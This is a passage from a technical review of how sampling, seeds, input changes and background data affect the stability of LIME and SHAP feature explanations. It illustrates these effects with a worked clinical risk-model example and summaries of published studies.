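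If blanking out one patch pushes the probability below the threshold, the algorithm discards that image and drops the patch from the search. The surrogate then has no data on how blanking out that patch, which may be the most important part of the X-ray, affects the probability. The number of samples is also hard to control. It averaged 173 for coarse patches and two levels, and 17,836 for fine patches and four levels.

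OptiLIME adjusts the kernel width and leaves the sampling unchanged. A wider kernel spreads the weight over more samples, which makes the coefficients more stable, but one linear function then has to approximate more of the model. In tests on a smooth curve with one input, widening the kernel increased stability but worsened the fit, measured by $R^2$. The user sets a target for $R^2$, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that meets it.

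Even with this method, a patient in a highly non-linear region gets an unstable explanation. Visani and colleagues explained a model of 20-year mortality for two people, with a target of 0.9. One of them needed a narrower kernel, so both of that person's stability indices were low. The search took about two minutes per person. Scores are harder to compare between people because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. The trade-off may also be less regular on other models than it was on the smooth curve. For the wine forest, Gaudel and colleagues found that the narrowest kernels fit worst, and that $R^2$ never exceeded about 0.6 in the two cases they plotted.

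Gaudel and colleagues propose drawing the samples close to the input and weighting them equally, so that most of them still count when the neighbourhood is narrow. This keeps the scores from collapsing to zero for smooth models. It does not work for text, because a word can't be partly present. Forests also still get scores of zero in a very small neighbourhood, because their output is flat between thresholds.

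### Repairs for KernelSHAP

The simplest improvement to KernelSHAP is to sample coalitions in pairs, matching each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. When one coalition in a pair gives a high output, the other usually gives a low one, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the lower variance of paired sampling to this negative correlation.

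There is also an algebraic reason. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the coalition and 0 if not. An interaction between two features has an effect only when both are present, so it enters the output as the product $z_iz_j$. The sum that the scores must add up to also fixes the sum of the two predictions for a pair, so only the difference between the pair's outputs can influence the scores. In that difference the product disappears:

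$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1$$

The right-hand side is linear, so KernelSHAP's regression can fit it exactly. Two-way interactions therefore cause no sampling error, as long as enough different pairs are sampled to determine the scores. Interactions among three or more features can still cause sampling error.

Suppose the two-feature risk model also receives age, which it ignores. The true scores are 0.3 for heart rate, 0.3 for lactate and 0 for age. If KernelSHAP draws four coalitions independently and gets {heart rate}, {lactate}, {age} and {heart rate, lactate}, the regression returns 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12, so age receives a fifth of the credit despite having no effect. If it instead draws {heart rate} and {lactate} together with their complements, it returns exactly 0.3, 0.3 and 0 with the same number of queries.

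Pairing has only a small drawback. Each draw takes two queries, so a fixed number of queries allows only half as many independent draws. Covert and Lee proved that pairing still reduces the variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP if the model satisfies a certain condition, and they saw a similar reduction for the original version. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing also helps the original version when samples are large. Many users' software already uses pairing. According to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), it is the default in shapr, an R package, and the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library also uses it.

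Leverage-score sampling changes which coalitions the method draws. A leverage score measures how strongly one data point can influence a regression. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often, while leverage-score sampling makes every size equally likely and uses weights in the regression to correct for the difference. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), this method had on average about half the error of basic KernelSHAP, which would need at least twice as many samples to match it. It also outperformed the optimised version in the SHAP library. The gain was largest with many features and few samples. Repeated runs still differ because the coalitions are still random.

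Another approach subtracts part of the error. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) uses the same coalitions to estimate Shapley values for both the model and a simpler approximation of it, whose exact Shapley values are known. The error in the approximation's estimate can therefore be measured and, if the two errors are correlated, used to correct the model's estimate. The method needs a good approximation and a reliable estimate of the correlation. One of the paper's methods for estimating the variance and covariance for KernelSHAP occasionally gave very inaccurate results.

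### Fixing the random seed

A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Sokol and Flach list fixing the seed, which takes one line of code, as one way to make LIME's explanations consistent. Every run then draws the same samples and returns the same scores, so any index of repeat stability reaches its maximum.

Fixing the seed leaves the error just as large. In the example with scores of 0.10 and 0.09, about 36% of seeds put the wrong feature first. A hospital that fixed one of those seeds would see the same wrong order for that patient on every run. Repeated runs normally reveal sampling error, but they can't when the seed is fixed. They also can't reveal it in DLIME or MindfulLIME, which have no random step to repeat.

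A fixed seed is still useful for keeping records, since an auditor can reproduce exactly what a doctor saw. Checking how far to trust the scores means running the method with several other seeds and looking at the spread. Covert and Lee's option for KernelSHAP takes less computation because it estimates the standard error of each score from the samples within a single run. If the display in the example showed 0.10 ± 0.02 and 0.09 ± 0.02, the doctor could see that the order of the two features is not settled.

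## Why similar inputs can get different explanations

Even with no sampling error, two patients whose heart rates differ by a couple of beats per minute can get very different explanations. Researchers can isolate this effect by using an exact method such as TreeSHAP, or by giving a sampling method the same random seed for both inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used the same seed before and after the change in its test with age bands. The median correlation between the two sets of LIME feature rankings was at least 0.986, compared with 0.944 between runs with different seeds on unchanged inputs.

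### The Lipschitz test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the usual test of input robustness in 2018. For each input, they searched for the nearby input with the largest local Lipschitz ratio, which is the change in the explanation's scores divided by the change in the input. They trained random forests on several public datasets, drew 200 test points from each (a chart caption says 100), and allowed changes of up to 0.1. LIME and SHAP are slow, so the search could try only 40 neighbours per point, compared with 200 for faster methods.

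Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published the results for these datasets as charts, without summary figures. In one example, from data on Boston house prices, two almost identical inputs had considerably different explanations. On a toy dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied between close neighbours for a neural network. With images of handwritten digits, small amounts of noise hardly changed the predicted probability but greatly changed some explanations, most of all LIME's. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that most methods are not robust, and that methods which only query the model are less robust than those which use its gradients.

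The test measures the worst case the search can find, which may be far from typical. For LIME and sampled SHAP, it also takes the largest of up to 40 noisy results, so it tends to pick neighbours where the sampling error happened to be large.

A large ratio has three possible causes. The model's behavior may change sharply between the two inputs, the explanation method may add variation of its own, or the altered input may be unrealistic.

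### Sharp changes in the model

In the worked example, the risk model's output jumps once heart rate exceeds 100 and lactate exceeds 2. SHAP therefore gives both features zero for a patient at (99, 3) and 0.3 each for one at (101, 3). If heart rates have a standard deviation of 20, the two patients are 0.1 standard deviations apart, and the Lipschitz ratio is

$$\frac{\|(0.3,\,0.3)-(0,\,0)\|_2}{0.1}=\frac{0.42}{0.1}=4.2$$

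The ratio is 85 for heart rates of 100 and 100.1, and it grows without limit as the two values approach the threshold from either side. Both explanations are still correct, so any method with a low ratio here would be wrong about at least one of the patients.

Many researchers therefore discard neighbours that the model puts in a different class. This removes the pair above, but an explanation can also change for good reason when the prediction stays the same. Suppose another model outputs 0.7 if *either* value exceeds its threshold. Both patients now have a predicted risk of 0.7. At a heart rate of 99, only the lactate is high, so SHAP gives heart rate 0 and lactate 0.6. At 101, either value alone would be enough to produce the same prediction, so the change to 0.3 each is justified.

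How much change a user should accept depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an engineer debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including erratic responses to background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the disease needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

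### Variation that the method adds

By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that, apart from sampling error, LIME gives the same explanation to any two inputs that fall into the same bins. Inputs on opposite sides of a bin edge can get completely different explanations, however close the inputs are. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

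Their formula shows what this does to the original risk model. With many samples, equal weights and no ridge penalty, LIME's score for feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid \text{bin of } j]-\mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. The bracket is the model's average output over samples in the patient's bin for that feature, minus its average over all samples. Suppose the heart-rate bins have edges at 80, 95 and 110, two thirds of the values that LIME draws from the 95-to-110 bin exceed 100, and half of all lactate samples exceed 2. The average output is then 0.225 overall, 0.30 in the 95-to-110 bin and 0.10 in the bin below it. The table gives the resulting scores for patients with a lactate of 3.

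| Heart rate | Model's output | SHAP's score for heart rate | LIME's score for heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 96 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

LIME's score changes sign between 94 and 96, even though the model's output stays constant. Between 99 and 101, the score stays the same even though the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so a Lipschitz test on this pair would rate LIME as perfectly robust.

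Small changes to an input rarely move a feature across a bin edge, so this version of LIME can do well in tests that use small changes. If each of 13 features has a 2% chance of crossing an edge, all 13 stay in their bins 77% of the time. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend more bins, or none, for users who care about a feature's exact value.

### Unrealistic inputs

Adding random noise to each feature separately can produce a patient record in which diastolic blood pressure is higher than systolic. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for that record is close to arbitrary, and a change in the explanation reveals little about real patients.

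Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, generated more realistic neighbours by grouping similar cases into clusters and moving each input about 5% of the way towards a typical case from a nearby cluster. On average, explanations agreed better across these neighbours than across neighbours made with random noise. In one of their tests, on the COMPAS reoffending data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoided artificial inputs by comparing only real people from a test set of about 600.

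Other tests search for the change that most damages the explanation. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) made small wording changes to a patient's description that moved "joint" from third to 11th place in LIME's explanation while the diagnosis stayed the same. This shows that such inputs exist, but not how often patients write them.

### What a smooth model guarantees

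Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that a smooth model has robust SHAP explanations. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, with and without the feature. Each output can move by at most $L\|x-y\|$, so the score can move by at most twice that. Combining the scores of all $M$ features gives

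$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\;\le\;2\sqrt{M}\,L\,\|x-y\|_2$$

With 13 features, the Lipschitz ratio can be at most 7.2 times $L$.

Few models are smooth everywhere, so the theorem also has a probabilistic form. If the limit on the model holds for a share $1-\alpha$ of neighbouring pairs, the limit on SHAP holds for a share $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. The two shares can differ because SHAP also runs the model on inputs that mix the patient's values with background data. In the "either" model, for example, the output for the patient is 0.7 at both heart rates, but when SHAP replaces the patient's lactate with the reference value of 1, the output jumps from 0.1 at a heart rate of 99 to 0.7 at 101.

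LIME without bins has a similar guarantee. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), its Lipschitz ratio is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit, but the surrogate then describes a larger region. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME with bins has no such guarantee, no matter how smooth the model is.

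Neither limit applies directly to forests or XGBoost, because a decision tree's output jumps at every threshold. The probabilistic form can still cover these models if few neighbouring pairs lie on opposite sides of a threshold.

Khan and colleagues checked the theory by training versions of the same neural network with strong, weak or no constraints on smoothness. SHAP's explanations were most robust for the most constrained version. A model with robust explanations is not necessarily smooth, because the guarantee runs only from smoothness to robustness.

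### Three methods on one neural network

Vascotto and colleagues (2024) tested only methods designed for neural networks, excluding LIME and SHAP on the grounds that both were already known to be unstable. For each input, they generated 100 neighbours, discarded any with a different predicted class, and averaged the rank correlations between the input's explanation and each remaining neighbour's. They counted an explanation as non-robust if this average was below 0.80.

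Vascotto and colleagues used a combination of three methods and found that between 15% and 30% of explanations were non-robust on six of the eight datasets. On the other two, the share was 66% for wines and 99% for mushrooms. The mushroom networks had classified every training case correctly, so an accurate model does not guarantee robust explanations. The researchers attribute the two high figures to using the same threshold for every dataset.

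They also trained three networks of different sizes on each dataset. On credit data, the networks disagreed about the class of 44% of the inputs with non-robust explanations and 18% of the others. A non-robust explanation can be a sign that the prediction itself is uncertain. The difference between the two groups was smaller on four other datasets. On the remaining three (beans, cancer and mushrooms), the networks disagreed no more often about inputs with non-robust explanations than about the others.

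The following year, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) did include LIME and SHAP. It compared both with DeepLIFT, one of the three methods from the earlier analysis, on the same neural network for each of five datasets. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
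| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

DeepLIFT needs access to the inside of the network. It compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, then passes the differences back through the layers to the features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows why its scores are robust in common types of network. As long as no unit switches on or off, the scores are a fixed linear function of the input, so a small change in the input causes a proportionally small change in the scores.

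DeepLIFT also does not use random samples, which makes its published comparison with LIME and SHAP hard to interpret. The comparison did not include repeated runs of LIME and SHAP on unchanged inputs as a baseline. If two runs on the same person had a rank correlation of only 0.3, we could hardly expect a higher one between two people with similar inputs. Sampling error may therefore account for much of the gap between DeepLIFT and the other two methods. The scores also do not measure whether DeepLIFT is more faithful to the model.

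### Why LIME looks robust in some tests

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about LIME. Its system chooses an explanation method for each prediction and has a language model put the result into words. On heart disease data with 13 features and a neural network, the paper describes LIME's Lipschitz ratio as under 0.7. The average over 100 patients was 0.16 for LIME and 1.76 for SHAP. On thyroid cancer data with 16 features and a random forest, the averages were 1.65 for LIME and 1.97 for SHAP.

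LIME did better than SHAP both in this study and in the comparison with DeepLIFT. The two studies differ on whether LIME is robust at all, which could be because they used different metrics. The Lipschitz ratio depends on the size of the scores, which rank correlation ignores. Suppose a change of 0.1 in the input turns LIME's scores of (0.03, 0.02, 0.01) into (0.01, 0.02, 0.03). The ranking reverses, so the rank correlation is −1, but the Lipschitz ratio is only 0.28. If SHAP's scores go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) for the same change in input, the ranking stays the same but the ratio is 1. LIME would then look more stable by the Lipschitz ratio, and SHAP by rank correlation.

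Leaving the features unscaled would also distort the ratio. This would affect LIME and SHAP equally, so it cannot explain the gap between them on one dataset, but it prevents comparisons between studies. Corrales and colleagues do not report whether they scaled the features or how large their changes were.

Whether LIME or SHAP is more stable can depend on the model being explained. Khan and colleagues scored each method by how often the explanations of neighbouring inputs stayed within a range of limits on the Lipschitz ratio, with higher scores being better. LIME scored higher than SHAP on all four datasets when the model was a neural network, but SHAP scored higher on three of them when it was logistic regression. On home-equity credit data, LIME scored 0.51 and SHAP 0.13 with the neural network, compared with 0.05 and 0.18 with logistic regression.

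Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME and KernelSHAP on 32 datasets with three types of model. They grouped the results by model accuracy, and LIME's scores changed less than KernelSHAP's in every group. In one group, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP. Sampling error probably explains some of KernelSHAP's poor results, because the study used only 200 samples per explanation. One dataset had 1,776 features, and 200 samples cannot determine that many scores.

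LIME was robust in that benchmark, but KernelSHAP was on average more faithful in all ten groups on cases that all three models classified correctly. LIME's kernel width was 0.1, narrow enough that its scores may have contained little information about the model.

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) used a random forest on four healthcare datasets and computed SHAP's scores with TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error. SHAP was less sensitive than LIME to small random changes in the input.

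| Test | Model | Measure | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Neural network | Share of pairs within limits on the ratio | LIME, 4 of 4 datasets |
| Khan and colleagues | Logistic regression | Share of pairs within limits on the ratio | SHAP, 3 of 4 datasets |
| Vascotto and colleagues, 2025 | Neural network | Rank correlation | LIME, 5 of 5 datasets |
| Corrales and colleagues, heart disease | Neural network | Lipschitz ratio | LIME |
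| Corrales and colleagues, thyroid cancer | Random forest | Lipschitz ratio | LIME, narrowly |
| Pereira and colleagues | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Average change in scores | LIME |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Random forest | Total change in scores | SHAP (TreeSHAP) |

The choice of metric can explain most of the disagreement about LIME, while model type and sampling error can explain changes in the order. The effect of larger or smaller input changes is still unclear because these studies also differ in everything else. The heart disease result is weak evidence that LIME is robust in medicine, since LIME's average ratio was ten times higher on the other medical dataset in the same paper.

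### Smoother models

Training a smoother model makes its explanations more robust without changing the explanation method. Khan and colleagues limited how much each layer of the network can amplify a change in its input. Whenever a training step pushes a layer's weights beyond the limit, the procedure moves them back within it.

Smoothing the model also changes its predictions. Suppose a smoother version of the risk model raises the risk gradually from 0.1 at a heart rate of 95 to 0.7 at 105, when lactate is above 2. SHAP then gives each feature a score of 0.12 at a heart rate of 99 and 0.18 at 101, instead of 0 and 0.3. Both explanations are faithful to the new model. But the patient at 99 now has a predicted risk of 0.34 instead of 0.1, and we would need medical data to tell which is closer to the truth. If the risk actually jumps at 100, the smoother model is wrong.

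### Averaging over neighbours

Averaging the explanations of nearby inputs can make them more similar without changing the model or its predictions. Suppose a monitor averages SHAP's scores over the 11 whole-number heart rates within five beats of the patient's own. At a heart rate of 99, four of the 11 exceed 100, so each feature's average score is 0.11. At 101, six exceed 100, and the average is 0.16. The averaged scores differ by 0.05, while the original scores differed by 0.3.

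The averaged scores are wrong for both patients because they in effect explain a smoothed version of the model, not the one the hospital uses. They attribute an extra risk of 0.22 to the patient at 99, for whom the model predicts none, and only 0.33 to the patient at 101, for whom it predicts 0.6. A doctor would see similar explanations for two similar patients and no sign that the model treats them very differently.

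Averaging is safer when the scores fluctuate around a steady value and the predictions barely change. Checking the predictions can catch cases like the one above, because the outputs for the 11 heart rates include both 0.1 and 0.7. It would miss the "either" model, whose output is 0.7 at all 11 heart rates.

### Averaging over several explainers

Combining several methods on the same input is another option, but a plain average can cancel real effects. If three methods give a feature scores of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the average is zero, even though the feature is important according to every method. In 2024, Vascotto and colleagues instead combined each method's ranking of the features by absolute score, with a penalty when the signs differed between methods. At their threshold of 0.80, 65% of explanations on the bank data were robust with this approach, against 45% with the plain average. On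 the wine data it did much worse, 8% against 57%. In their tests, the combined explanation was never more robust than the best individual method.

Their 2025 study averaged the explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the majority class of the most similar training cases. On the bank data, the average had a robustness score of 0.66, below the neural network's 0.79. The average also no longer explains the model that made the prediction. If the random forest relies on lactate and the neural network on heart rate, the average shows both as important, even when the doctor is using only the forest.

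The 2024 analysis also describes a way to warn users without changing the scores. It labels an explanation "uncertain" if the explanation passes the robustness test but the explanations of similar past cases suggest it should fail. On the income data, 7% of explanations received this label. The explanation for the patient at 99 could keep its correct scores of zero, with a warning that a slightly higher heart rate would change them. The warning requires explanations for about 100 similar past cases as well as for the patient.

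## How the choice of comparison data changes an explanation

A SHAP score measures a difference between the explained case and the background data. If the background data changes, the score can change even though the patient, the model and the prediction stay the same.

In the worked example, a patient with a heart rate of 101 and a lactate of 3 has a predicted risk of 0.7. Compared with a reference patient whose heart rate is 80 and lactate is 1, heart rate and lactate each score 0.3. The hospital could instead use a reference patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 1.

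| Values kept from the patient | Input to the model | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (110, 1) | 0.1 |
| Heart rate | (101, 1) | 0.1 |
| Lactate | (110, 3) | 0.7 |
| Both | (101, 3) | 0.7 |

Heart rate now changes nothing in either order, while lactate adds 0.6 in both:

$$\phi_{\text{heart rate}}=\tfrac12(0.1-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.7)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{lactate}}=\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)=0.6$$

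Both explanations are exact. The new reference patient already has a heart rate above 100, so only lactate separates the two patients.

Background data usually contains many reference patients. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the scores computed against a background set are the average of the scores computed against each of its members. For this patient and model, the members fall into only four kinds.

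| Reference patient | Heart rate's score | Lactate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only heart rate high | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only lactate high | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both high | 0 | 0 |

On a general ward where these groups make up 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of patients, heart rate scores 0.27 and lactate 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.57, which is how far the patient's risk is above the ward's average of 0.13.

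*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that users should choose the background data to fit the comparison they want to make. A ward nurse may want to know why a patient is at higher risk than the others on the ward, while a cardiologist may want to know why the risk is higher than for a healthy person of the same age. Patients very similar to the one being explained are often a poor choice of background data. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that background data centred closely on the explained case gives scores near zero unless the model is strongly non-linear around that case.

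The scores also depend on which model output they explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching from a model's probability to its log-odds, a rescaled form of the same probability, can reverse the sign of a feature's score and change which feature ranks first.

### How many reference patients

Averaging over every past patient is slow, so users often average over a random sample, and the scores vary with the sample. If the hospital draws 100 reference patients from the ward above, heart rate outranks lactate in about 7% of draws, although lactate ranks first when the whole ward is used. With 1,000 reference patients, this practically never happens.

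In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the size of the background data affects SHAP explanations in intensive care. They used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The patient died in 3,958 of these. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the admissions to predict death, then explained its predictions for the other 13,476. They used Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT and needs no random coalitions, so only the background data varied between runs. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds.

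The table gives the variance of the absolute SHAP scores across the 100 draws, added up over all patients, for four of the 21 variables.

| Variable | 100 reference patients | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 271 | 44 | 24 |
| Age | 153 | 22 | 11 |
| Heart rate | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| Lactate | 23 | 7 | 3 |

Using ten times as many reference patients should cut the variance to about a tenth, and it roughly did for blood pressure and age. For age, the sums imply a typical deviation per patient of about 0.11 with 100 reference patients and 0.03 with 1,000, on a scale where the predicted risk runs from 0 to 1. For this network, a deviation of 0.11 could easily change which variable ranks first for a patient, although the SHAP software's documentation suggests that 100 reference patients are enough.

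Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute scores across all patients. They split each ranking into quarters and checked whether each quarter contained the same variables. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as the background grew from 100 to 1,000. A stricter measure of whether neighbouring variables kept their order rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables changed rank less than those in the middle. Rankings for individual patients probably vary more, because adding up scores from thousands of patients evens out many of the fluctuations.

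They advise using as large a background as computing resources allow, since the running time grows in proportion to its size. The study covers one dataset and one network, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found a similar pattern with KernelSHAP. Each repeated run in that study used a new background of 100 cases. On the larger credit dataset, a transformer network's top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs, and the first feature alone differed in 43%. With 1,600 cases in the background, the top three differed in 19% of pairs. That dataset has ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to use every coalition, so the variation probably came from the background data. On the diabetes data, the disagreement almost disappeared once the background contained all 313 training patients.

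A common shortcut replaces the background data with a few typical cases, found by clustering the data. In the same study, this made repeated runs agree much better. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed from those from the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size. The typical cases form a different reference population, so even very stable scores can describe a comparison that nobody intended.

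### Which reference patients

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, also used MIMIC-III and Deep SHAP. They kept the background the same size but changed the share of its patients who had died from 8.8%, as in the database as a whole, to 50%.

The ranking of the variables changed, although the most and least important ones stayed much the same. Liu and colleagues marked 14 scores that looked abnormal with the first background, such as an age score that went against the general trend of higher risk for older patients. Eleven of these disappeared with the second background. Liu and colleagues recommend balanced backgrounds, partly because models built on the variables ranked highest that way predicted death better.

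That is a reason to use balanced data when selecting variables for a new model. It is weaker evidence about explanations for individual patients, because a score that breaks the trend may correctly reflect an interaction in the model. Balancing also changes the baseline against which a prediction is explained. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.3. If the average prediction for the background is 0.1, the scores add up to +0.2 and explain why the risk is above average. If balancing raises the average to 0.4, they add up to −0.1 and explain why the risk is below average. A doctor who sees only the scores could find the second explanation reassuring.

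### Measurements that depend on each other

Mixing a patient's values with those of a reference patient can produce impossible combinations, like the unrealistic neighbours in some robustness tests. If the patient's blood pressure is 85/50 and the reference patient's is 130/90, keeping only the patient's systolic value gives 85/90, with diastolic pressure above systolic. SHAP includes the model's output for this case in its average, even if that output is arbitrary. LIME has the same problem with tabular data.

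Marginal SHAP, the usual version, accepts these combinations. Conditional SHAP avoids them by drawing the absent values only from patients who match the explained one on the features that the coalition keeps. The two versions define the value of a coalition $S$ differently:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

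Here $x_S$ contains the patient's values for the features in $S$, $X$ is a random patient from the background data, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains the random patient's values for the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

A model that ignores heart rate shows the difference. Suppose it outputs 0.7 if lactate exceeds 2 and 0.1 otherwise. Half of all patients have a heart rate above 100. Of these, 80% have high lactate, compared with 20% of the others. The average risk is then 0.4. For the patient at (101, 3), the two versions give:

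| Version | Average risk given heart rate only | Heart rate's score | Lactate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Conditional SHAP gives heart rate a score of 0.09 because high lactate is more likely when the heart rate is high. The score describes what heart rate indicates about the prediction, even though changing the heart rate would not change the prediction.

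In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect with real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it is correlated with the features the model did use. Marginal SHAP gave it no credit.

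Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each. In the first, they ranked the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, as expected, because the test itself changes features one by one. In the second, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one of them.

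A doctor who wants to check whether the model relied on a faulty sensor needs marginal scores. Conditional scores are more useful for finding markers of a disease, or for detecting that a model uses other features as a stand-in for one its developers deliberately left out. Neither version shows what would happen to the patient if treatment changed a value. Predicting that requires causal assumptions about the disease.

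Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute, because each coalition needs its own estimate of how the absent features depend on the present ones. A poor estimate can be worse than ignoring the dependence. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) used a linear model of how readings depend on earlier ones and tested it on synthetic patient records. Compared with marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP halved the error for one survival model and doubled it for another.

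Conditional SHAP scores also vary between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the top feature changed at least once in five runs for 10% of diabetes patients with one network and 13% with another. The rates for marginal SHAP were slightly higher, at 14% and 17%, but the settings were not equivalent.

The choice of version can affect users' confidence without improving their accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they define an absent feature. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets, one on maternal health. No version reliably improved their accuracy. With conditional explanations, however, the odds that a participant reported higher confidence were 1.58 times the odds with no explanation, while marginal explanations had no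 clear effect. Few of the cases were medical, so these figures may not apply to doctors.

### Missing values filled in by rule

Patient records have gaps, and many models need a value for every feature. In *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026) followed a typical procedure of removing features with more than half of the values missing and filling the remaining gaps with the median or, for categories, the most common value. They compared SHAP's results across diagnostic tasks, but not across different ways of filling the gaps.

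SHAP treats a filled-in value like a measured one. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 101 and no lactate test, and the hospital's software enters the median lactate of 1. Compared with a reference patient whose heart rate is 80 and lactate is 3, SHAP gives heart rate a score of 0.3 and lactate a score of −0.3 under the original risk model. The explanation attributes a reduction in risk to a normal lactate that nobody measured. Marking filled-in values on the display could keep readers from mistaking them for measurements.

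Missing values in the background data affect other patients' explanations. Suppose the model uses only lactate and 30% of the reference patients have high lactate. The average risk is 0.28, so lactate scores 0.42 for a patient with high lactate. If half of the high values are missing and the software enters 1 for each, the average falls to 0.19 and the score rises to 0.51.

Software often fills gaps in repeated measurements by copying a neighbouring reading. Anokhina and colleagues filled their background data both forwards and backwards in time. Filling backwards can give a reference patient a value for Monday that nobody measured until Tuesday.

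### Background data that is out of date

Suppose the hospital moves its risk model from the ward to intensive care but keeps the ward's background data. In intensive care, 30% of patients have normal values, 40% have only a high heart rate, 5% have only high lactate, and 25% have both. The table gives the scores for the patient at (101, 3).

| Background data | Average risk | Heart rate's score | Lactate's score |
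|---|---|---|---|
| General ward | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Intensive care | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The two features look almost equally important with the old data, but lactate looks nearly three times as important as the other feature when the comparison uses patients now in the unit. The old scores are still correct as a comparison with ward patients, but an intensive-care doctor is unlikely to read them that way. Computing the scores exactly with TreeSHAP would give the same misleading result, because the reference population would still be ward patients.

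A new sensor causes a different problem. For a linear model, marginal SHAP gives feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the background average. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the risk for each unit by which blood pressure falls, and a new cuff reads five units too low. Every patient's predicted risk rises by 0.05, and so does the score for blood pressure.

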